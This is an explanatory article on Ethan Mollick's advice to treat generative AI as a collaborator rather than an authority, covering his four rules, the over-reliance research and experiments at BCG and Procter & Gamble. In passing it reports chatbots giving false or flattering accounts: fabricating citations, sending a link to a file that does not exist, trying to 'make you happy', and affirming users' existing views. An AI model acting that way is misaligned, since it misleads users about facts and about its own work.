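# Generative AI as a collaborator, not an authority: Ethan Mollick's co-intelligence and its critics

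## What does it mean to treat AI as a collaborator rather than an authority?

Co-intelligence is Ethan Mollick's term for thinking and working with generative AI while the person guides and corrects it. Generative AI is software that produces text, images or code on request, though the discussion around Mollick is mostly about chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. He explained the idea in *Co-Intelligence: Living and Working with AI*, a bestseller for general readers published in April 2024. Roughly, he advises readers to use these systems for nearly everything, assume any answer may be wrong, and stay in charge of the result.

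Mollick is an associate professor of management at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. According to the Wharton School's *Ethan Mollick* page, he co-directs its Generative AI Labs and studies how AI affects work, entrepreneurship and education. He has a doctorate from a management school, spent years building teaching simulations before chatbots arrived, and writes a newsletter, One Useful Thing. In October Penguin Random House (2026) published *Co-Existence*, his follow-up to *Co-Intelligence*, about living with machines that sometimes outperform their users.

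People often reduce Mollick's position to "treat AI as a collaborator, not an authority". How to follow that advice depends on how a chatbot produces its answers.

### Why a fluent answer can be false

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that developers train on an enormous body of text to predict how a passage continues. Given a question, the model calculates how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is. It picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Before release, developers also train the model on people's judgements of which answers are better, which is why the output reads like a helpful reply.

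That procedure doesn't guarantee that the continuation is true. It often is, because on well-documented subjects the likely continuation and the true one are usually the same. They differ where little has been written about a subject, or where the training text repeats a mistake. *Instructors as Innovators* (Mollick and Mollick, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot that recommends teaching to pupils' "learning styles", an educational myth that is widespread on the web.

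A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Ethan Mollick and his Wharton colleague Lilach Mollick (2023) warn in *Assigning AI*, a guide for teachers, that such errors are most common in quotations, sources and citations. References follow a regular format, so a model can easily produce a convincing one for an article that doesn't exist. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) recall the lawyers who filed a court brief citing six non-existent cases. They add that models present invented material in the same fluent and often confident language as everything else. Asking the chatbot what went wrong doesn't help much. In a passage from his book quoted in Lynch Insights' *Co-Intelligence*, Ethan Mollick warns that the explanation will look right but have nothing to do with the process that produced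 the error.

These warnings date from 2023 to 2025, and models have improved a lot since then. Many now search the web before answering, so users at least have sources to check. In June 2026, Mollick wrote in One Useful Thing's *Co-Existence and the End of Co-Intelligence* that AI now outperforms people in important areas of work but is still far from perfect. So false answers are rarer, but users still can't identify them by how they are written.

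### One question, three ways of using the answer

Suppose a student writing about the French Revolution asks a chatbot whether Marie Antoinette really said "Let them eat cake". The chatbot replies that she almost certainly didn't. It correctly explains that Rousseau told the story about an unnamed princess in his *Confessions*, in a passage from the 1760s, when Marie Antoinette was still a child in Austria. But it also cites a journal article that doesn't exist, complete with volume and page numbers, on how the line came to be attributed to the queen.

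If the student regards the chatbot as a tool, she asked her question to find out where to look. She takes the title of Rousseau's book to the library, reads the passage and forms her view from that. When she can't find the article, she shrugs, as she would at a dead link. Her essay doesn't depend on whether the chatbot answered yes or no.

Or she may treat the chatbot as an authority and defer to it. She writes that the queen never said it, copies the reference into a footnote and moves on. She believes the claim only because the chatbot produced it. The claim is true, but the reference in her footnote is made up.

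If she treats the chatbot as a collaborator whose work she weighs, its answer makes her more confident that the story is probably false. But she also checks the answer against what she knows and can find out. She compares the dates, asks the chatbot for the best case on the other side, and looks up both references. She keeps the Rousseau reference but can't find the article, so she drops it and is more careful with the rest of the answer. She could defend her conclusion in the essay without mentioning the chatbot.

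Here the tool user and the collaborator do much the same thing, because there is a book to check. They differ more when there is nothing to look up. If the student wants to know whether her opening paragraph is persuasive, treating the chatbot as a pointer to sources doesn't help. Treating it as a collaborator means considering its answer as she would a classmate's comment, maybe arguing with it, and then accepting or rejecting it.

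A plain tool can also be an authority. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) notes that people let a calculator settle their arithmetic without redoing the sum. Under the paper's test, such deference is legitimate if the user understands well enough what the device can and cannot do. A researcher who has a chatbot summarise articles she selected herself could pass that test for that task.

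Yang and Ma, in *Towards a typology of epistemic relationships in human–AI interaction* (2026), drew on interviews with 31 academics and found five relationships with AI, including "instrumental reliance", "co-agency collaboration" and "authority displacement". The relationship varied with what the academics were doing. So "tool", "authority" and "collaborator" probably describe how someone uses a particular answer better than they describe the person or the machine.

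### When deferring would be the better policy

The collaborator view needs an argument, because deferring to a better-informed source is often sensible. Most patients, for example, accept diagnoses they cannot check.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, describes the philosophical version of the dispute. One view, preemptionism, is that the output of a recognised authority should replace the user's own reasons. Preemptionists argue that if a source is right more often than you are, mixing your opinion into its verdict makes you less accurate than accepting it outright.

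An invented example shows how strong this argument is. A chatbot answers 950 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a student working alone answers 700 correctly, with their errors independent of each other. They will disagree on about 320 questions, of which the chatbot is right on 285 and the student on 35. If she overrules it in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, she will get 825 questions right, compared with 950 if she always defers. If she overruled it on exactly the 35 it got wrong, she would get 985. She therefore does better by weighing the chatbot's answers than by deferring to them only to the extent that she can tell the 35 cases from the 285.

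Lange replies to preemptionism that the system may have missed something the user knows, and that its good record encourages her to assume it hasn't. Lange also argues that a user who replaces her own reasons with an opaque verdict gets no new reasons, so she has nothing to fall back on when the verdict is wrong. Lange proposes treating the output as a "contributory reason", one consideration to integrate with the rest. This is close to the collaborator view, although Lange was not writing about Mollick.

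Spelled out, though, the rule is more deferential than it sounds. The user should hold back in four situations:

- the question lies outside the system's validated domain;
- there is evidence of bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable authority disagrees;
- she has reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

Otherwise she defers. With a narrow medical-imaging system that has been through rigorous clinical validation, that could mean accepting most of its output. But Lange thinks few current systems will easily qualify as authorities, and presumably nobody has validated the student's general chatbot on anecdotes about Marie Antoinette. On this reading, "not an authority" is a judgement about how reliable a system has proved to be at a given task, and it could stop being true for some tasks but not others.

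### Whose phrase is it?

"Collaborator, not authority" looks like other people's summary of Mollick. His own comparisons have changed. *On-boarding your AI Intern*, an early post in his newsletter One Useful Thing, presents AI as a weird, somewhat alien intern. His book describes a "thinking companion" that helps people reflect on their choices rather than making them; a University of British Columbia blogger quotes the passage in *AI & Relationships*. By November 2024 he had replaced the intern with an "infinitely patient new coworker" who forgets everything between conversations, in a passage that Simon Willison's Weblog (2024) quotes.

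The word "collaborator" comes mostly from Mollick's interpreters. A reviewer for AMT Lab, an arts-management site, uses it to paraphrase him and adds "perhaps a fast intern". The host of The Art of Manliness podcast uses it to introduce him, and education writers for ASCD have turned his idea into a "co-intelligent collaborator". The idea that AI is not an authority has firmer support in his own writing. In *Assigning AI*, Mollick and Mollick want students to treat a chatbot's comments as "one possible form of feedback" and not assume they are correct.

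The summary is fair, but "collaborator" covers both interns and coworkers, whose work calls for rather different kinds of checking. You check an intern's work because you know more than the intern does, but a coworker may well know more than you. Mollick gave up the intern comparison because he thought recent models were likely better than any intern one could hire.

All of these comparisons liken AI to a person. In a webinar that Knowledge at Wharton wrote up, Mollick called this an "interesting trap." He said that treating the system like a person is the best way to work with it, but that users still have to remember it is software.

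### Reliance and its failures

Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish reliance on AI from trust in it. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output or handing it a task, while trust is an attitude. They separate the two because how much people rely on a system doesn't always match how much they trust it. A student with a deadline in an hour may rely on a chatbot that she doesn't much trust.

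Over-reliance means using AI output beyond what its accuracy warrants, as the student did by copying the fabricated footnote. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring correct output, as a classmate would by throwing out the Rousseau passage merely because it came from a chatbot. A single answer can lead to both mistakes, since it can be right in one sentence and wrong in the next.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion instead of searching for and weighing the evidence oneself. It is one explanation of over-reliance, alongside time pressure and limited attention. People seldom over-rely on purpose. The student may have skipped the catalogue because the footnote looked finished, without ever deciding to trust it.

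The usual safeguard is a human in the loop, a person who reviews an AI's output and can change or reject it before it takes effect. Mollick traces the phrase to the early days of computing and automation, and made it one of the book's four rules. In their classroom papers, Mollick and Mollick want students to fill this role "at every point". But a person can have the chance to reject an output without reviewing it properly, as when a student skims an answer and submits it.

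### Advice and prediction

The collaborator view combines advice with a prediction, and the two are easily confused. The advice is to use the system, question what it produces, and decide for yourself. The prediction is that people who think of AI as a collaborator will follow this advice. The advice could be excellent even if the prediction is false.

Most of the dispute is about the prediction that people will stay engaged when they work with AI. Hardly anyone recommends accepting a chatbot's answers without checking them. Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), cited in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), found in an experiment that people who followed AI recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than people who stayed engaged with the reasoning. Mollick's own writing is mainly advice. When he says in *Co-Intelligence* that being in the loop keeps a person's skills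 sharp, he is describing people who do stay in the loop, which leaves open how many of his readers will. Mollick and Mollick acknowledged in 2023 that their classroom approaches were "largely untested".

Some evidence does fit the prediction. *To Use or to Refuse?* (2025), a study of engineering design students, describes a team that treated AI as a teammate, put the same prompt to four different chatbots and reviewed the answers together in what the paper calls "hallucination fire-drills". But treating AI as a teammate may not have caused this checking, since students who are inclined to question a chatbot's answers may also be more likely to describe it as a teammate. Another team in the same category reported that AI had "shaped every stage" of its process, which could mean close collaboration or heavy dependence.

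Some of the contrary evidence comes from Mollick himself. He writes in the book, as Lynch Insights quotes it, that most participants in a writing experiment by the MIT economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang didn't bother to edit the AI's text, and that he sees this problem repeatedly. The experiment didn't test whether thinking of the AI as a collaborator would have changed that, but it suggests that the idea has to overcome a tendency to accept the AI's text unedited.

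People may also misjudge whether they are treating AI as a collaborator or an authority. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) examined records of real chatbot use for the kind of subjective personal questions that people used to take to friends or experts. Participants asked chatbots these questions more and more over time, and they tended to underestimate how often they did it. After seeing their own usage patterns, they said they wanted to cut back.

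## What does Co-Intelligence tell people to do, and why?

Most of the book's practical advice comes from its third chapter, which takes up fewer than twenty of its 256 pages and sets out four rules:

1. Always invite AI to the table.
2. Be the human in the loop.
3. Treat AI like a person, but specify which kind.
4. Assume this is the worst AI you will ever use.

Later chapters apply the rules to AI as a creative partner, coworker, tutor and coach. All of this depends on the first chapter's image of AI as an "alien mind" that people have built.

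### Why "alien"?

Mollick calls AI alien because it seems human in conversation but doesn't have the strengths and weaknesses you would expect in a human. He doesn't mean that it is conscious, and in the introduction to *Co-Intelligence* he describes something that interacts well with people "without being human or, indeed, sentient". Johnson (2025) quotes one of Mollick's examples in *Book review of "Co-Intelligence"*. The models of the time wrote good sonnets but couldn't keep a poem to exactly fifty words, because they handle text as tokens rather than words.

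Mollick and his coauthors call the uneven boundary between what AI does well and what it does badly the jagged frontier. You can't tell which side a task falls on from how hard it seems. The developers can't tell you either, because they understand technically how the systems work but not entirely why the systems can do so much.

Mollick also thinks that advice from a strange mind could help people past biases "that come from us being stuck in our own minds". The University of British Columbia blogger who quotes this in *AI & Relationships* questions how alien a system that learned from human writing can be, and says it might just steer users towards whatever views dominate its training data. Mollick would probably reply that these systems are good at combining distant ideas. In the book, he asks one for business ideas that involve fast food, lava lamps and fourteenth-century England. But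 he also told Stanford Seed (2024), a Stanford institute that works with entrepreneurs, that a chatbot gives an average sort of answer unless the user pushes it elsewhere, so its opinions seem less alien than its errors.

### Always invite AI to the table

The full first rule, which AMT Lab quotes, is to try AI on everything you do, "barring legal or ethical barriers". The reason is the jagged frontier. Mollick told Stanford Seed that nobody knows what AI can do in your particular job. He said OpenAI has no secret manual and has never thought about how to help a small business owner in Sierra Leone. People therefore have to find out by experimenting, which he estimates takes about ten hours as a rule of thumb.

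In practice, someone might spend a fortnight asking a chatbot to help with every email, report and meeting plan, and notice where it helps. Mollick expects the first results to disappoint, and wants people to carry on anyway. In *Getting started with AI*, a November 2024 post on One Useful Thing, he discusses a study in which doctors with access to GPT-4 diagnosed no better than doctors without it, while ChatGPT alone did better than both groups. He thinks this was partly because the doctors were inexperienced with chatbots. Many used it like a search engine, and only a fraction realised they could paste in the whole case history. The other reason he gives is that doctors overruled the chatbot when it was right, which complicates his second rule.

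Mollick's "always" applies to trying AI, and people can stop using it for a task afterwards. In a later interview, Masters of Scale's *Your 'AI crisis' is totally normal but you'll be fine*, Mollick said that, based on his group's research, AI grades better than teaching assistants in most cases. He still grades his students' papers himself because he thinks he owes it to them.

The rule assumes that users can tell good output from bad. If they can't, ten hours of practice may only make them more confident. Mollick partly deals with this by telling people to start in their own area of expertise, where they can quickly see whether the AI is right. But what an accountant learns about AI and tax returns may not hold for employment contracts, and people often most want help with things they can't do themselves.

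Mollick told Masters of Scale that this rule was the thing he was most right about. In June 2024, Willison quoted him reporting that readers said it had affected them more than anything else in the book.

### Be the human in the loop

Under the second rule, the user provides what Mollick calls "crucial oversight", partly because chatbots hallucinate. In a passage that AMT Lab quotes, he suggests thinking of a chatbot as trying to meet several goals at once, an important one being to "make you happy". If so, users should be especially careful with answers they like.

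He also thinks people should stay involved because they are still better than AI at some things. "Whatever you're best at, you're almost certainly better than the AI is", he told Stanford Seed in 2024. A job is a bundle of tasks, so on this view people keep the ones they do best and hand over some of the others.

One Useful Thing's *I, Cyborg* (2024) describes how Mollick, while writing *Co-Intelligence*, told a chatbot to be Ozymandias, a pompous critic whose job was to simplify a chapter. He followed its advice about what to cut but kept his jokes, though its feedback was that they might seem forced. He could overrule it because he already had a view about what makes his writing appealing.

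So the rule works only if the person is better than the AI at something that matters to the result, and is paying attention. Mollick said at the time that people might not keep that advantage. By his account, the best models in early 2024 wrote better than most people but worse than good writers, so even then an average writer had rather weak grounds for overruling a chatbot's prose.

He later told Masters of Scale that people take this rule "the wrong way". They think it means humans must always keep control of AI, which he said was clearly untrue. He meant something more like building a system around yourself in which AI supports you and does some of the work you are bad at. His version is looser than the rule AMT Lab's reviewer took from the book, which was to always be sceptical of what AI produces, and it doesn't specify who checks the work you are bad at.

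### Treat AI like a person, but specify which kind

Mollick readily admits to anthropomorphism, which means attributing human traits to something that is not human. In *On the necessity of a sin*, which he published on One Useful Thing just before the book came out, he explains that he is speaking metaphorically when he writes that an AI "thinks" or "decides". He does it because he believes people work best with AI when they think of it as "an alien person rather than a human-built machine".

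Mollick describes asking GPT-4 for an animated image that zoomed in on a dog. It replied that this was impossible. After a pep talk, it gave him a link to a file that didn't exist. When he sternly pointed out that it hadn't written any code, it produced the animation. Someone who expected ordinary software would probably have given up after the first reply. Mollick thinks managers and teachers are often the best users because they have experience correcting others.

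The second half of the rule is meant to give the chatbot context. If you tell it that it is an expert marketing manager in India who focuses on technology ventures that work with the US, its answers will be less generic. But a persona mostly changes the tone and direction of the answers. Mollick warned in the same post that telling a chatbot to act as Bill Gates won't get you better business advice, and by November 2024 he was also warning that a role can sometimes make answers less accurate.

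Mollick used to compare AI to an intern and now compares it to a patient but forgetful new coworker. In Business Insider's *A Wharton professor says AI is like an 'intern'* (2023), the intern "lies a little bit" to please the boss. By November 2024, he thought the intern analogy made people use AI in very constrained ways.

Each part of the new analogy implies a piece of advice. A new coworker doesn't know what you want, so you ask for a report on remote learning that might convince a business school dean at a regional Midwestern university to fund a programme, rather than just a report on the topic. A forgetful coworker needs the background documents again in each new conversation. And because a chatbot never gets annoyed, you can ask for thirty ideas instead of five. The forgetfulness may be the first part to go out of date, since Mollick had already noted in March 2024 that chatbots were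 getting longer memories across conversations.

This advice assumes that people can talk to software as if it were a person without starting to believe that it is one. Mollick knows this is difficult, and he spoke of an "interesting trap" in his Wharton webinar. But he thinks the habit is worth the risk because he estimates that it gets people "90% of the way there", as quoted by Knowledge at Wharton.

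### Assume this is the worst AI you will ever use

The fourth rule is about planning. If AI fails at a task today, you shouldn't assume it will still fail next year. Willison quotes Mollick suggesting that people and organisations keep an "impossibility list" of tasks that AI can almost do and retry them whenever a new model comes out. Mollick's example in July 2024 was writing a satisfying mystery for someone to solve. In his 2023 One Useful Thing post about the AI intern, Mollick gives two reasons for looking ahead: to plan for what AI might help you with, and to work out what you don't want it to do for you.

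The rule assumes that models will keep improving and that users will get the improved ones. The first assumption has held up well. Johnson, reviewing the book in December 2025, found it already somewhat dated, and its claim that language models struggle with basic maths now seems outdated. The second assumption is less reliable. In August 2025 Mollick complained, in a passage Willison quotes, that people who asked GPT-5 a question sometimes got the best model available and sometimes one of the worst, and that the model might switch within one conversation.

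AI's progress also creates a problem for the second rule, because if people stay in charge by being better than AI at something, each improvement in AI leaves them in charge of less. Mollick's answer in 2024 was that people should keep building expertise in what they do best, so that they stay ahead of AI.

### Centaurs and cyborgs

Mollick uses two images to describe how to divide work with AI, which the rules don't specify. A centaur splits a job into clearly separate parts for the person and the AI. A cyborg passes the same piece of work back and forth with the AI. In 2026 he added the conjurer, who hands a whole task to AI agents and judges the result. In the 2023 intern post, though, he used "centaur" for the closely mixed work that he now calls cyborg.

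Mollick works as a centaur when he chooses the statistical methods for an analysis and lets AI draw the graphs. He worked as a cyborg when he got stuck on a paragraph of the book and asked AI for ten versions in four styles. He rarely used any of the text, but the versions got him writing again. He suggests that people start as centaurs and gradually become cyborgs, when they will have "found a co-intelligence".

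Suppose the director of a small charity is applying for $40,000 to run an after-school reading club. As a centaur, she divides the job between herself and the chatbot. She decides what the club will do, what it will cost and what the charity can promise, and writes those sections herself. She has the chatbot turn the funder's guidelines into a checklist, lay out her budget as a table, and cut the finished text to the word limit.

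She checks each piece when it comes back. She compares the checklist with the guidelines and finds that the checklist leaves out two letters of support. She adds up the budget, then reads the shortened text against her original. "We hope to reach 60 children" has become "we will reach 60 children", so she changes it back.

As a cyborg, she works through the proposal with the chatbot a paragraph at a time. She writes two sentences on why the neighbourhood needs the club, dislikes them, and asks for ten alternatives. She uses none of them, but one gives her the idea of opening with the closure of the local library. Then she types "Children who attend will" and lets the chatbot finish the sentence. It adds that they will gain eight months in reading age. A funder would like that claim, but she finds no evidence for it in her records and deletes it. She then asks the chatbot to read the draft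 as a sceptical grant officer. She agrees with its criticism that her evaluation plan is vague, but rejects its suggestion of workshops for parents because nobody on her staff could run them.

The centaur checks at three points, and each time she has something to compare the output with. The cyborg makes a decision every minute or two, often with only her own knowledge to go on, and by the end she may not remember which figures were hers. She would be wise to trace every number and promise in the final draft back to a source. But she has thought about every sentence, while a busy centaur could easily approve the budget table without checking it. When people move from centaur to cyborg, as Mollick suggests, their mistakes probably get harder to isolate, although by then they should know the AI's weaknesses better.

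### The Button

The director could also skip all this and ask for a complete proposal. Mollick wrote about that temptation in a 2023 post, *Setting time on fire and the temptation of The Button*. "The Button" is his name for a button that drafts text for the user, which he expected to see in every major office program. In *AI's ability to write for us* (2024), an excerpt from the book, Mollick predicts that everyone will press it, including scientists writing grants.

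Mollick argues that people anchor on the first idea the machine gives them, so even a draft they rewrite completely is "tainted by the AI's influence". They also think less, because the AI has done the analysis, and they lose the chance to learn from their mistakes and develop a style. These effects worry him more here than factual errors do.

The second rule doesn't fully solve this problem. The director could catch the invented eight months by checking an AI draft carefully, but she wouldn't learn what she would have proposed without the draft. If Mollick is right about anchoring, she should write something herself before she asks for help, which is roughly how he says he wrote the book.

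Mollick also worries about what documents mean to their readers. A letter of recommendation has value partly because a professor spent time on it. Yet he expects AI to write better letters than most of those he receives, so a professor who insists on writing without it may be hurting the student. In 2024 he was still writing his own letters and wondering whether he should. He thinks grant applications also matter partly as a sign of time and thought, but in the Wharton webinar he recommended that startup founders use AI to write them. His answer in the book, as far as he has one, is that people will have to "reconstruct meaning" in this kind of work.

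### The more AI does, the more there is to check

The first two rules compete for the same time. If an employee gives a chatbot four documents a day and spends fifteen minutes checking each one, she spends an hour in total. If she follows the first rule and gives it twenty, checking them just as carefully takes five hours. If she has only an hour, she can spend just three minutes on each.

Better AI may make this worse. *Why great AI produces lazy humans* (Mollick, 2024), another excerpt from the book, describes an experiment by Mollick's coauthor Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, who hired 181 recruiters to judge 44 job applications. Recruiters with high-quality AI spent less time on each résumé, followed the recommendations blindly and made worse decisions than recruiters with low-quality AI. Dell'Acqua called this "falling asleep at the wheel": when the AI is very good, people have little reason to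 pay attention. Mollick thinks the same thing happened to management consultants in an experiment he helped run, who did worse with AI on a task designed so that the AI would get it wrong. If AI keeps getting better, as the fourth rule assumes, then on Dell'Acqua's account people will check it even less, which is fine only if the remaining errors are rare or minor enough.

Mollick comes closest to a solution when he sorts tasks by how much attention they need. You do "just me" tasks yourself. Delegated tasks are ones you don't want to spend long on but still review, and automated tasks are ones you don't check at all. In 2023 he expected the automated category to be very small "for now". Sorting tasks this way saves attention for the work that matters, and it makes the second rule less absolute than it sounds.

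The second rule doesn't help people who can't judge the output. In another 2023 post on One Useful Thing, Mollick notes that AI is most useful where you already have some expertise, since you are still responsible for the work you delegate. But in the Wharton webinar he recommended AI to founders who need a contract reviewed and can't afford to hire extra help. He admitted in the intern post that he doesn't know Python and just used whatever code the chatbot gave him. His defence, in the Stanford Seed interview, is that a fairly accurate AI still beats most of the advice entrepreneurs will get. That may well be true, but it is an argument for deferring to the AI, and the second rule was supposed to be about overseeing it.

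### What Mollick had already conceded

Critics often make points that are already in Mollick's writing from 2024, though he worded some of them more cautiously than others. He was careful about judgement, and wrote only that "thoughtlessly handing decision-making over to AI could erode our judgment". He was blunter about drafting, because he thought the AI's influence would survive even a complete rewrite. He also wrote that people who let AI take over, instead of using it as a tool, can damage their learning, skills and productivity. In December 2024, in a passage Willison quotes, he added that AI is least helpful in the deep work that made people experts.

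Mollick was just as open about the risks of treating AI like a person. He accepted that users may believe machines share their feelings, give personal information to companies without realising it, or misunderstand how the systems work and who controls them. According to AMT Lab, the book quotes a warning from the researchers Gary Marcus and Sasha Luccioni that the more false agency people ascribe to these systems, "the more they can be exploited". Mollick still treated AI like a person because he found it useful and thought people would do it anyway. He even suggested that an obviously fake personality might make people more careful, since nobody would completely trust a stressed-out intern called Sydney, but he gave no evidence for this.

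In Co-Intelligence, Mollick agrees with critics that AI can weaken judgement, make writing less original and mislead people about what it is, but he doesn't concede that his own advice might contribute to the problem. The people who get into trouble in the book are mostly those who paste in a question and accept the answer, and his remedy is to stay in the loop. To disagree with him, a critic would need to show that people who try to follow all four rules get into the same trouble.

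## Does working with AI as a collaborator produce better work?

In two large company experiments that Mollick co-authored, people with access to AI mostly did better work than people without it. Neither experiment had a group in which the AI worked alone, so they don't show whether the people improved on what the AI would have produced by itself. In studies that do include such a group, adding a person often makes the result worse.

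Mollick helped design both experiments, contributed to the prompt training and helped frame the findings. The numbers look solid because the researchers registered their plans in advance and the graders didn't know who had used AI. His involvement is a better reason to look closely at the researchers' interpretation than to doubt the numbers.

### The consultants and the jagged frontier

The jagged frontier got its name from an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), about 7% of the firm's consultants at non-managerial level. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) reported the first results as a working paper. The peer-reviewed version in *Organization Science* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reported somewhat smaller gains. The experiment used the April 2023 version of GPT-4, so the results are now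 mostly of historical interest as a measure of what AI can do. They are still informative about how professionals behave when they don't know where an AI is weak.

Each consultant first did a similar task without AI, which gave the researchers a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to prompt it.

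About half of the consultants, 385 people, had to develop a new shoe for a neglected market. They were given 18 small tasks, from brainstorming ideas to drafting a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 could do such work well from simple prompts. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the tasks and worked 25.1% faster than those without it. Their work averaged 5.7 out of ten for quality, or 5.9 with the training, against 4.4 for consultants without AI. That is a gain of about 32%, compared with the more than 40% reported in the 2023 paper.

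Consultants in the bottom half on the baseline task improved by 31% with AI, compared with 11% for those in the top half, according to Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026). Some of the overall gain may have come from things other than originality. When design students with experience in footwear marked the individual shoe ideas for creativity alone, the advantage of using AI shrank to between 12% and 14%. The 2023 paper also reported that people using GPT-4 produced ideas that were more alike.

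The other 373 consultants had to advise a fictional company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet seemed to point to one brand, but details in the interview notes pointed to another. The researchers built the case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong if someone simply pasted in the materials. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those given GPT-4 alone and 60% of those given GPT-4 and the training.

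The gap between the two AI groups is only marginally significant, so the training may not have done harm, but it didn't protect anyone either. It taught prompting rather than Mollick's four rules, so the study didn't test his advice. Still, the participants were experts doing familiar work with their bonuses partly at stake, and they were free to reject the AI's answer. Their mistakes were also hard for others to spot. Graders who didn't know the right answer found the AI users' recommendations more coherent and persuasive, even when they were wrong.

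The experiment didn't measure how often this happens at work. The researchers tested one task outside the frontier, which they chose because GPT-4 failed at it. A current model might well solve it.

The researchers also first described centaurs and cyborgs in their data in the 2023 paper. They identified the two styles by studying consultants who had used AI and still got the brand case right. That makes both styles look successful, but the researchers were still investigating whether either one improved results. The paper doesn't rule out that many of the consultants who chose the wrong brand also used these styles.

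### What made AI a "teammate"

The second experiment compared an AI collaborator with a human one. For *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2026), Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues randomly assigned 791 employees of the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble to work alone or in pairs, with or without an assistant built on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. In one-day online workshops between May and July 2024, participants developed ideas for real problems in their own business units, knowing that leaders would see the best proposals.

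The table compares the four groups. The gains in quality and positive emotions are in standard deviations, a measure of how much results vary between people.

| Who did the work | Gain in quality | Proposals in the top tenth | Gain in positive emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | baseline | 5.8% | baseline |
| Two people | 0.24 | 9.5% | 0.27 |
| One person with AI | 0.37 | 7.7% | 0.46 |
| Two people with AI | 0.39 | 15.0% | 0.64 |

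One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. The gains were modest, roughly 6% from adding a human partner and 10% from adding AI.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the AI a teammate because it supplied three things that people usually get from human teammates: better results, expertise from outside their own field, and a lift in mood. Without AI, researchers working alone proposed technical solutions and commercial staff proposed commercial ones, but with AI this difference disappeared. AI users also reported more enthusiasm and less anxiety and frustration over the course of the task.

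The experiment compared people who had AI with people who didn't. It did not assign some participants to treat the AI as a teammate and others to treat it as a tool. Many participants submitted proposals in which the AI had written more than three-quarters of the sentences, while others kept none of its text and apparently used it to brainstorm or check ideas. The amount of AI text in a proposal doesn't show how closely someone collaborated with the AI, because a person who pasted in most of a proposal may have debated it with the AI at length first.

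Pairs of people working with AI scored higher than pairs without it and produced a larger share of the top proposals, but neither difference was large enough to rule out chance. Dell'Acqua and colleagues use the difference in scores to estimate that about 60% of the benefit to people working alone came from the AI standing in for a colleague, though they call this estimate indicative rather than definitive.

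Human colleagues seemed to be better than AI at helping people choose among their ideas. Everyone had to come up with five ideas and choose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about half the time, compared with only about 37% for groups with AI. The AI users still ended up with better ideas, because all five were better to begin with. One possible explanation the researchers suggest is that human teammates disagree with each other, whereas AI tends to affirm what people already think. They also note that people may not have used the AI to choose at all.

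Procter & Gamble gave money to the Harvard institute involved in the study, four of the authors work for the company, and another had been its paid consultant. The authors say they kept full intellectual independence. The company wanted better products, and neither experiment measured what participants learned or could do afterwards without AI.

### Better than the person, or better than either?

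Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, distinguish augmentation from synergy, two standards that people often confuse. Augmentation means that a person does better with AI than alone, while synergy means that the combination does better than either the person or the AI alone.

An experiment in their review, by Cabrera and colleagues, shows how much this matters. Suppose a website wants to identify the fakes among 100 hotel reviews. At the experiment's accuracy rates, a person working alone classifies 55 correctly, a person with an AI's suggestions classifies 69, and the AI alone classifies 73. If the website compares only the first two numbers, it will conclude that the collaboration works. But it would get four more correct answers, and save the person's wages, by simply accepting the AI's classifications.

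The same experiment included photographs of birds, and on those, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. The AI again got 73 out of 100, but people alone got 81, and people with the AI got 90.

The right standard depends on the alternative. If the law requires a doctor to make the diagnosis, the choice is between a doctor with AI and a doctor without it, so augmentation is the right standard. If an employer could use the AI's output directly, the second standard is more relevant. Better accuracy wouldn't be a reason to keep a person involved in that case, but there may be other good reasons, such as having someone who can answer for the decision.

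Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI.

The average covers both gains and losses. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, which is the skill the student with the 1,000 questions needed to beat her chatbot.

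The BCG and Procter & Gamble experiments meet only the first standard. GPT-4 may have been able to do well on the shoe tasks by itself, since consultants in the 2023 paper who copied more of its text tended to get better marks. That could also mean that the better consultants wrote better prompts and so had more worth copying. Without an AI-only group, we can't tell how well GPT-4 would have done alone.

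The meta-analysis is strong evidence about how people take advice from AI, but much weaker evidence about how they write or plan with it, which limits its use in judging Mollick's advice. Most of the experiments involved choosing between fixed options. In more than 95% of the combinations, the AI offered its input and the person then made the final decision, which is much less collaborative than going back and forth over a draft. Only three experiments divided the task between person and AI in advance, as a centaur would. Their average result was positive, but with so few experiments it could easily have been chance.

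### Ignoring good advice and accepting bad

People can get worse results from a good AI by trusting it too little as well as too much. *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025) is an interview with Alex Moehring of Purdue University about an experiment in which fact-checkers saw an AI's estimate of how likely each statement was to be true. When the AI was very confident, the fact-checkers did worse than it would have done alone. Some overrode it even when it gave a statement a 95% chance of being true. Moehring's main explanation is that they thought their own information was much better than it was.

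Moehring also described an experiment with more than 225 radiologists. The AI was more accurate than about three-quarters of them, yet access to it did not change their average accuracy. Access helped when the AI was confident and hurt when it was unsure. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight and also counted the same evidence twice.

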